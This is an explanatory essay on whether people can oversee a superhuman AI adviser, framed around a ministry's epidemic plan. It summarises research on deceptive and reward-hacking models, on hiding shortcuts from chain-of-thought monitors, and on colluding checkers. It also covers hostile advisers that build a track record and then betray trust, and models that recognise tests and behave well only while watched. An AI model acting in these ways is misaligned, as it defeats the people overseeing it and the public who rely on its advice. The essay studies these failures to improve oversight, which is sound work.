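| Public announcements | The text includes every fact on a required list | How millions of people will react |

With a certificate for the deliveries, officials could skip thousands of timetable entries and check only a page of assumptions about roads and refrigerators. A certificate for the announcements would save them almost no checking. Certificates would help most if the system's mistakes were accidents in long calculations, as OpenAI's sign error was. An adversarial adviser would keep the calculations correct and put the flaw in an assumption.

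The system could also exploit the fact that many plans meet the same requirements. If the standard vaccine and the slow-acting one both pass every item on the chemists' list, the system can supply a valid certificate for either, so its degree of control over that choice is still 1. The ministry could remove the choice by using the forum post's rule and asking for the valid formula that comes first in a fixed order. That would stop the system from picking the harmful formula on purpose, but the rule might still select it by chance.

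The ministry can therefore safely demand certificates for a schedule or software with a clear specification. If it demanded them for everything, it would have to reject most of the plan. Certificates make premise 1 false for a valuable class of questions, and AI is making that class larger. But premise 5 still holds for advice that depends on unknown facts or on how people will behave.

### Explanations that persuade

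A system that cannot supply a certificate can still explain its advice. A false claim can have a convincing explanation, so an explanation does not guarantee that the advice is right, though it may look like a certificate because both give reasons. Under the FDA's test for medical software, for example, the question is whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, but they can do so and still be misled.

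Training can make this worse. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers people rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this method with evaluators who had only a few minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing, even though nobody had trained them to deceive. Evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and about 18 points on programming problems. This is the danger Ngo had described, that feedback on plans rewards whatever evaluators rate highly.

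Those models were far weaker than today's, but later work found a similar pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one of the paper's three tests, RLHF also greatly increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Paltering is especially a problem for the ministry, because officials could check every sentence of an explanation, find each one correct and still reach the wrong conclusion.

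Honest explanations do not reliably help people reject bad advice either. In the experiment with an AI that drew on several types of data, people who saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice caught fewer of its errors. They may have taken the extra detail as a sign of quality.

An explanation is more useful when it gives the reader something to test. Chemists can't do much with an AI system's statement that "our analysis supports this formula," but if it tells them that the compound breaks down within six hours at body temperature, they can put it in a warm flask and measure. They can check that claim without trusting the system, although the system still chose which claims to mention.

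### What a model writes while it works

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model uses this text to work on the problem, the text may reveal things that a polished explanation would leave out, such as a plan to cheat. Developers monitor it for that reason.

An accident at Google showed how training can spoil this record. A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results:

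| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it left out of its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the result as an example of why Google does not penalise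 what a model writes in its reasoning.

Such accidents do not always do visible damage. OpenAI also found that some of its training had exposed models' reasoning to the programs that graded them, but it found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The accidents may also be hard to notice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of one model's reasoning records to the training reward and also affected two earlier models before anyone caught it.

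Reasoning records may become less useful even if developers avoid these mistakes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. The researchers cautioned that their measures are imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

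The ministry should still read whatever reasoning it can get. If the system wrote that step 212 was there to please the evaluators, officials would have an excellent reason to reject it. But they would learn much less from finding nothing suspicious, because a model that takes shortcuts without mentioning them leaves reasoning that looks the same as that of a model that takes none.

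## Checking only part of the advice

The ministry cannot get certificates for most of its plan, and it cannot rely on what the system writes about the parts without them. Officials can still examine some of the plan closely. They do not have to confirm every step, as long as their checks make it unlikely that a harmful plan gets through.

Suppose the ministry adopts the system's plan unless a check finds a serious flaw, in which case it falls back on an ordinary plan. If the check catches a particular flaw with probability c, the ministry has a 1 − c chance of adopting a plan with that flaw if the system recommends one, and no chance otherwise. The system's degree of control over whether the country gets a plan with that flaw is therefore 1 − c.

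### Spot checks

Suppose officials spot-check 40 of the 400 steps, chosen at random, and examine each so well that they would recognise any serious flaw in it. If k steps are flawed, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

P(miss) = 360/400 × 359/399 × … (k factors) ≈ 0.9ᵏ

Officials miss every flaw about 12% of the time when 20 steps are flawed, but 90% of the time when only one is. To have a 90% chance of finding a single flaw, they would have to examine 360 steps, too many for a spot check.

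Spot checks therefore work well against carelessness, which tends to leave many errors. An adversarial adviser needs only one fatal flaw, and adding a second would raise its risk of being caught from 10% to 19%. If inspectors recognise only half the flaws they look at, they miss a single flaw 95% of the time and all 20 about 35% of the time.

The adviser can make a flaw harder to find by splitting it between two steps that are each sensible alone. Suppose one step stores vaccine in school refrigerators and another cuts the power to closed schools. If an official checks a random sample of 40 of the plan's 400 steps, the chance that it includes both is 40/400 × 39/399, or about 1%. An official who examined both would still have to think of comparing them. Checking every pair of steps in the plan would take 79,800 comparisons.

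Even checking every step can miss a fault in the overall method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined AI solutions that reach the answers to hard science problems by a shortcut. For example, an AI might solve a problem meant to test mathematical analysis by bisection, which approximates a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. Every step is correct, so a program that looks for faulty steps has nothing to find. When the researchers used such a program to detect shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged had used one.

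Officials can improve on a purely random sample by concentrating on the steps that could do the most harm. If only 20 steps could cause a catastrophe, they can examine all 20 and use the remaining time to sample the others. But to do this, they need to know which steps are dangerous.

### Ruling out recognisable dangers

A pharmacist who does not know which of two drugs would suit a patient better may still know that taking both would be fatal. This knowledge allows a one-sided check, which can show that a recommendation is bad but not that it is good.

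The ministry could refuse any plan that uses a known poison, gives the system control of money or equipment, or includes a step that officials could not reverse within a month. Officials can apply these rules without understanding why the plan is supposed to work. But the rules cover only dangers that people have met before and can see in the plan itself, which excludes a compound that harms people in a new way or an announcement whose effect on the public nobody can predict.

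Such rules also reject good advice. Suppose 10% of plans are harmful, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the harmful plans and 20% of the sound ones. If the ministry refuses every plan with a warning sign, the harmful share of the plans it adopts falls from 10% to 2.7%, but it also rejects a fifth of the sound plans. That may be worthwhile if the harmful plans are accidents, but an adversarial adviser would pick a harmful plan without a warning sign.

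A stricter rule would list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The ministry might accept only familiar steps that it can undo, such as short school closures. An adversarial adviser would then have much less opportunity to do harm, because the ministry would refuse dangerous steps even if nobody had thought to forbid them. But the rule would also exclude every new vaccine, which removes much of the reason for asking a superhuman system.

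### Two games of chess

*Deception Chess* describes a test on the forum LessWrong of whether a person can use advice from stronger advisers when some of them are lying. A weak player faced a computer opponent, with three better players advising him. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose, but he did not know which was which.

In the first game the player, Alex, won with advisers rated very roughly 700 points above him, a large gap in chess. He concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to identify the liars. Because he knew that some advisers were deceiving him, he also avoided positions that looked risky, even when advisers strongly recommended them. A one-sided check like this tends to reject good advice as well. Near the end, for example, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but everyone else distrusted it.

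Alex's victory is less encouraging than it sounds, because he finished 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game was decided before he got the chance. At one point the liar invented a worry about a trapped queen to steer Alex away from what he thought was the best move. The danger turned out to be real, and the lie saved Alex from a possible disaster.

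The second player, Max, was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, and he lost. When he was short of time, he made a capture that one liar had suggested, even though the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. The advisers could explain very little to him beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his suggestions. The organiser worried that the wider gap in skill had helped the liars.

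The organiser's two games show that a person can sometimes choose good moves while trusting the wrong adviser. Max's game also suggests that honest advice is of limited use to someone who cannot tell it from a confident lie. But the organiser ran only these two games, and the player, advisers and opponent differed between them, so we cannot tell how much the skill gap mattered.

### Critics and debate

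The ministry could ask a second AI system to look for flaws in the first one's plan. This critic reads all 400 steps, objects to one and explains why. An official then only has to check that objection. Christiano expected recognising a flaw that has been pointed out to be much easier than finding it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong AI model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In some runs the judge read only the proposer's defence, and in others it also read a critic's argument.

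The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. In one pair, the judge had done its own checking in at least 67% of the correct verdicts reviewed, but in 31% or less with a critic. An official who reads the critic's report and passes on its conclusion without checking it makes the same mistake, and now depends on two advisers she cannot judge.

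Debate gives the original adviser a chance to answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it:

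1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function line by line and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one line, which relies on a library of existing code.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company's computers run a different version of the library.

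The judge can now settle the matter by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the program. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman described the hope that people who rely on an answer would come to understand why it is correct and defer little to the model. If debate achieved this, premise 1 of the control argument would be false for many questions that people cannot check alone.

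### Flaws that neither side can find

The example works because the reviewer knows where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

The problem arises in a debate about a number more than 600 digits long that is known to be composite but is extremely hard to factor. A liar claims that the number has no smaller factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. An honest debater can prove by another method that factors exist, so at least one of the two claims must be false, but can't say which without learning something about where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the liar splits that claim again.

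The liar can also make the same reply to the honest proof, claiming that some step must be wrong but that they don't know which. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error. When the judge checks a step, it is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

This trick might be easy to ban, because dividing up a search for factors looks different from a normal proof. The physics questions in the tests were more troubling. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim the same way, and so on. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

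They had no solution. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contained many flaws. The same limits apply to spot checks. They also believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Later researchers have tried to stop the liar from winning this way. One method requires the debaters to write out their whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it, but this gives up most of the saving that debate was supposed to bring.

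Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed what the opponent has to do. One AI, Alice, still divides her argument into smaller claims. The other, Bob, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further Bob's probability was from the truth.

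Suppose Alice's argument contains 400 claims, one of them is false, and neither AI can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess and would be wrong 399 times out of 400. Under the new rules, he can say that the argument certainly contains a false claim, and give each claim a 1 in 400 chance of being it. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/400 and she gets almost no reward.

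However, Bob could say the same about a true argument that depends on all 400 claims, and Alice could not earn much by defending it. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to keep out false ones. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper. The corrected proof, dated July 2026, shows that an honest Bob can win on average without much more computing power than Alice.

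A newer protocol makes the link with spot checks explicit. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that Alice defends a scientific claim that counts as true if most of the published papers support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of them. Bob picks a paper at random from those she cited as support, and his chance of catching a false one is at least

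(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

After ten independent picks, the chance that he has caught her is about 94%. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, she could have misreported only one of them, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules he does not have to, because she loses if he can show that her argument depends on too thin a margin.

Li and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy for both sides on each question. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how people reach them.

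These results would do more to help the ministry judge whether its plan will work than whether it is safe. Officials can ask for a plan with five separate measures, any three of which would end the epidemic, so that a mistake in one would not matter much. But a single harmful step, such as a vaccine that damages organs, makes the whole plan unsafe, even if the other 399 steps are safe. The claim that all 400 are safe is therefore too fragile for these protocols to accept. The ministry could ask for robust evidence, such as many independent studies of the vaccine, but it would need such evidence for every potentially dangerous step.

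### How well weak overseers do

Theorems about debate assume that the judge gets the final, simple questions right. Experiments can show what happens when real judges face stronger systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it.

They measured strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of 11. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system being overseen had a general ability 400 points above the first overseer's:

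| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates are also generous because they let overseers work in a chain, with the best number of links for each game. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

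In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers more than defenders, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote hidden code that worked. Engels and colleagues used simple games and models that are now old and that deceived because they were told to, so we can't infer much about a superhuman adviser from the exact percentages. The difference between the games is more useful, because it suggests that some kinds of checking remain more reliable than others as the adviser improves.

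Results from 2026 give debate somewhat more support, at least with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with AI, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

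Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one of the two answers made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI today are usually in the second situation, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A ministry might therefore judge the AI advice it receives better if it added an opposing system.

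People who read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time. Groups that voted, giving more weight to confident members, were right 65.3% of the time, and letting people discuss the debate did not help. People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of the total.

Debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the reasons people gave for their verdicts. Those who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, but none of the ways of reasoning protected people from the biases studied.

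Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI did not reliably help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though that fall could be due to chance.

Developers can also use debate earlier, to train the adviser. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate took fewer shortcuts to a high score than models given ordinary training on another AI's feedback. Other researchers found in 2026 that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Training through debate may make bad advice rarer, but it does not help the minister recognise the bad advice that remains.

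### If the checker helps the adviser

Critics and debaters protect the ministry only if at least one of them is willing to expose the other. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems would do better by cooperating with each other. He imagined one AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, both do better by deceiving the humans than by competing for their approval.

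Yudkowsky thought that two AI systems could predict each other without exchanging messages, by reasoning about each other's code, and that a group of such systems could behave like a single agent. A second system's opinion would then add nothing to the first's, however different their aims.

Christiano replied that realistic proposals do not depend on what the AI systems want. Developers can keep adjusting a checker until it raises convincing objections to other systems' plans, and discard the versions that don't. In his view, Yudkowsky had to show separately that the systems would want to cooperate and that training could not select for checkers that raise objections anyway.

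His reply is strong for flaws that people can recognise once a checker points them out, because developers can then reward the checker for finding them, but it is weaker for flaws that nobody could confirm during training. A checker could also behave well in training and stay silent later, when the stakes are high enough. The ministry could test it by planting known flaws in a plan, but a checker that could tell these from the adviser's own flaws might report only the planted ones. Yudkowsky's objection assumes that each system can reliably verify what the other will do. A less capable checker might be unable to, though it would also find fewer flaws.

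Some computer scientists have tried to do without the second AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives ways to check a single untrusted system, provided that its answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgments behind it were wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this kind of check takes by rewinding the system, which people can do to a computer program but not to a human adviser.

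After the AI has worked out its answer, the checker saves a copy of its state. The checker asks about one small part of the work, restores the copy, and asks about another. Because the AI does not remember the earlier questions, it cannot adjust its later answers to fit them. The checker then compares a random sample of the answers with the truth. If the conclusion could be false only when many of the underlying judgments are wrong, even a small sample will probably include a wrong one.

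In a test where handwritten digit recognition stood in for human judgment, the checker typically needed about 76 such comparisons, even for a calculation that involved 67 million. The protection fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the rewinding does not reach. It also applies only to robust conclusions, so it removes the danger of cooperation but not the problem of the single fatal flaw.

### How much control each check removes

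The table assumes that officials refuse any plan in which a check finds a serious flaw. The numbers come from the examples above.

| Check | Where it lowers the system's degree of control | Where control stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Random check of 40 steps | 20 flawed steps: about 0.12 | One flawed step: 0.9. Two sound steps that clash: 0.99 or more |
| Rules against known dangers | Dangers that officials can see in the plan: close to 0 | New or delayed dangers: up to 1 |
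| AI critic | Flaws that the critic reports and an official can confirm: close to 0 | Flaws that the critic misses or hides, or that officials cannot confirm: up to 1 |
| Debate that refuses fragile arguments | Two thirds of papers said to support a false claim, ten picks: about 0.06 | Errors that the human judge cannot recognise even in the final, simple question: up to 1 |

Several checks help most against accidental flaws. If three checks each miss half of all flaws, and miss them independently, only one flaw in eight gets past all three. Against an adversarial adviser, another check is worth adding only if it can catch something the others miss. For the slow-acting vaccine, a five-year trial would do that, but a second critic working from the same one-year data probably would not.

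## Trust earned by a track record

A minister who has no further way to check an AI system's plan may still have a good reason to adopt it. If the system's plans ended five earlier epidemics, she can rely on that record, as a patient relies on a surgeon's. The patient can't tell whether an incision is safe, and few drivers could follow the engineer's calculations for a bridge they cross. They would be worse off if they refused help from everyone whose work they could not judge.

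A good track record can justify an adviser's authority, but it doesn't show that the adviser has none. A patient under anaesthetic has given the surgeon full control of the operation, and the surgeon's good record is a reason to do so.

### The case for deferring

Philosophers call an adviser an epistemic authority if it is much better placed than you to know the truth about a subject, and is able and willing to help you learn it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems could qualify even if they have no beliefs, because their reliability is what matters.

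He first considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with such a system's answer. The "track-record argument" for this view comes from earlier work on human authorities. If an adviser is reliably right more often than you are, mixing its view with yours will make you wrong more often than following it would. Most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm made more mistakes as a result.

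Lange still rejects complete deference. The user may know something that the system did not take into account, and the system's success encourages people to assume that nothing was left out. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when they are wrong, but an AI system may show no such signs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis also has no basis for judging the next one.

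He proposes that people defer to a proven system by default, but withdraw or reconsider in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
4. The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

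These conditions would help the ministry only with problems that somebody has noticed. If the five earlier epidemics were all influenza and the sixth is not, the minister should stop deferring. She should also reconsider if parents tell her that families will travel to districts with open schools. But if the system had a good record with vaccines, the slow-acting vaccine would pass all four tests, because nobody has found an error, disagreed or thought of a reason against it.

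Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve default deference. Some medical imaging systems come close to deserving it. They work in a narrow field, have gone through rigorous clinical validation, and let clinicians question odd results.

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight in some situations. He says that people using AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice less when it would help them most. He argues that people who know they misjudge difficulty should commit in advance to following the AI, and compares this to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they fail to commit, he argues, others may make the commitment for them.

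For example, suppose a doctor sees 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones. She is right on 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, while the AI is right on 90% of both. If she could tell easy cases from hard ones, she would trust herself on the easy cases and the AI on the hard ones, and get 94 right. If she mistakes every hard case for an easy one, she trusts herself on all 100 and gets 86 right. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 right, so she should commit in advance to following it if she mistakes more than half of the hard cases for easy ones.

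By Hobbes's test, a commitment to follow advice turns it into a command, and in *Lavender* an English court struck down the decision of a minister who had bound himself in this way. Himmelreich openly argues for delegation, and he may well be right where somebody has measured the AI's accuracy on hard cases. His argument in the hospital example depends on the 90% figure, which the hospital has to get from a track record.

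### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an adviser has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make the record very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians often look for the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

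(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so with 95% confidence, the failure rate after n clean cases is at most about 3/n. After a thousand clean cases, that upper bound is 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 50 grave decisions is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%.

| Clean cases | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 50 decisions at that rate |
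|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.15% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.005% |

The first row shows the ministry's own position. Five successes in five epidemics are compatible with a system that fails almost half the time. The table uses the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases.

These are upper limits, so the adviser's true failure rate may be much lower. If the ministry began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, after 1,000 clean cases it should expect about a 5% chance of a failure in the next 50, rather than 14%. But if one failure could kill a large part of the population, even 5% is far too high. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the ministry would need about three million clean cases. No ministry will ever see that many epidemics, though an app that plans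 a million journeys a day could reach that number of cases in three days.

### Cases unlike the next one

The calculation assumes that the past cases are independent, that their results are known, and that they are representative of future decisions. A thousand district plans from one epidemic are hardly independent, because they share a virus and a forecast. If the forecast happened to be right, all thousand plans will look good, and the ministry will have learned little more than it would have from one.

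A missing result can also look like a success. For five years, the slow-acting vaccine would count as one of the system's successes. If only one failure in ten is detected, 1,000 apparently clean cases are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%, ten times the figure in the table. If a certain kind of failure is never detected, no number of clean cases can limit how often it happens.

The adviser may also change, because developers often replace their models. The model that planned the response to the fifth epidemic may not be the one that plans the response to the sixth. The old record is still some evidence if the developer built the new model with similar methods, but the ministry can't simply add the new model's cases to the old model's total.

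Even if an adviser hasn't changed, a new task may call for different skills. In a discussion about handing AI research over to AI, one participant imagined a kind and well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy and makes terrible choices. The musician's years of good behaviour were sincere and gave real evidence of kindness, but not of skill at running an economy.

An adviser can also have the skill without the good intentions. *The Confidence Game* (2026) therefore models AI agents whose ability and honesty vary separately. A thousand good delivery schedules show that a system can schedule deliveries, but they are evidence of its honesty only if a dishonest system would have acted differently in the same cases.

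### An enemy that behaves like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can demonstrate reliability, an adviser gains credibility by giving accurate and valuable information over a long period. A hostile adviser can also gain credibility this way, and will tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to make deception worthwhile.

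Suppose a hostile system could gain 1 unit of whatever it values by sabotaging a ministry's delivery schedule, but the ministry would catch it and never consult it again. If it keeps the ministry's trust, there is a 10% chance that the ministry will later ask it to choose a vaccine for the whole country, and sabotaging that choice would gain it 10,000 units. Waiting therefore gains it 1,000 units on average, so the system will produce excellent delivery schedules and then sabotage the vaccine choice if asked to make it.

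Bayes' rule shows what the ministry can learn from those schedules:

Odds that the adviser is honest after n successes = starting odds × [P(success | honest) ÷ P(success | hostile)]ⁿ

Suppose the ministry starts with a 10% suspicion that the system is hostile, so the odds of honesty are 9 to 1. An honest system would get 99% of schedules right, and so would a hostile one that is waiting to act. Each success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1, and they are still 9 to 1 after a thousand successes. The same record is strong evidence against incompetence. If a less able system would get 95% right, 100 successes multiply the odds in favour of the abler one by about 62.

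The 3/n bound is a valid upper limit on the failure rate for low-stakes schedules, but it does not apply to the choice of vaccine.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a political example based on earlier research by Kreps and Wilson. A board, perhaps of a trade union club, appoints a chair for each of five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board every term. An efficient candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows a different one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the efficient candidate shares its views, so for a single term it would pick the dull one.

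Over five terms, the board picks the efficient candidate for at least the first four. He follows the board's policy for the first three whatever his real views, because he wants to keep the job. Throughout that time, the board's belief that he shares its views stays at one third. In the fourth term, a candidate with different views has an even chance of showing them. If he still behaves well, the board's belief rises to

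(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

In the fifth term, a candidate with different views has no future appointment to protect, so he follows his own policy if the board picks him again.

The board can expect about 4.2 units from this arrangement over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate, so a reputation can make even an opponent useful for a while. But in this game a betrayal loses the board only the 0.5 units that the dull candidate would have provided. A vaccine that damaged people's organs would do more harm than three terms of good delivery schedules could make up for.

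The example also shows that good behaviour is informative when an opponent might well have misbehaved, which is why the board learned something in the fourth term. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) make the same point about promises. When people think an opportunist would probably break a promise, a kept promise makes them more confident that the person who made it is honest. A track record therefore builds justified trust if it includes occasions on which a hostile adviser would have misbehaved.

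One way to create such occasions is to raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied repeated advice in which one side controls the stakes, and found that they increase over time if the possible conflict of interest is large. The ministry could use the system for one clinic, then one district, then a region. This would expose an impatient enemy early, when it could do little damage, but a patient one would notice the rising stakes and wait, and nobody knows how patient an AI system would be.

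An adviser might also betray people more than once. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) analyses a pattern in which the adviser tells the truth until trust reaches an upper limit, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then rebuilds it. If the limits are 90% and 60%, an adviser trusted at 75% could be in either the truthful or the deceptive phase. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that advisers in such models typically build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust. A ministry could survive this cycle in advice about delivery schedules, but perhaps not in advice about vaccines.

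Judging advisers by their reputation can lead even an honest one to give worse advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who has exactly the same goals as the decision-maker but does not want to look biased. In the model, if the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. For example, if the best vaccine supplier were a business partner of an AI system's developer, an honest system designed to protect its reputation might recommend a worse supplier to avoid suspicion.

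### Tests that the adviser can recognise

The ministry could try to create temptation by staging a grave decision, such as choosing a national vaccine, and then examine the system's recommendation without acting on it. Good advice would be strong evidence of honesty if the system mistook the test for a real decision and the ministry already knew which answers were harmful.

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may still have good intentions and behave just as well in real use, as a pilot who knows she is in a flight simulator may fly equally well in a real aircraft. But it could also behave well only because it suspects that somebody is watching. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence the more reliably a model recognises them.

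Suppose the ministry tests the system with 50 staged decisions. An honest system passes them all, while a hostile one passes every test it recognises and betrays the ministry in half of the others. If the hostile system recognises 80% of tests, it passes each with probability 0.9 and all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A clean result would then lower the ministry's estimate of the chance that the system is hostile from 10% to less than 0.1%. If a hostile system recognises 99% of tests, it has a 78% chance of passing all 50, and a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 8%.

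Realistic tests can also deter betrayal. A hostile system that can't distinguish a staged decision from a real one has a reason to give good advice in both, because any betrayal might expose it. But this deterrent is weakest for the decisions that matter most. A system that sees infections rising in thousands of independent hospital records, news reports and laboratory results may be confident that the epidemic is real, and it needs only one such opportunity to do harm.

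### Handing safety research to AI

The same questions arise in AI safety research, where mistakes could affect every later system. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, perhaps 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many did by 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their models have already contributed to their own development. As AI gets better at training its successors, it could outpace the people trying to keep it safe.

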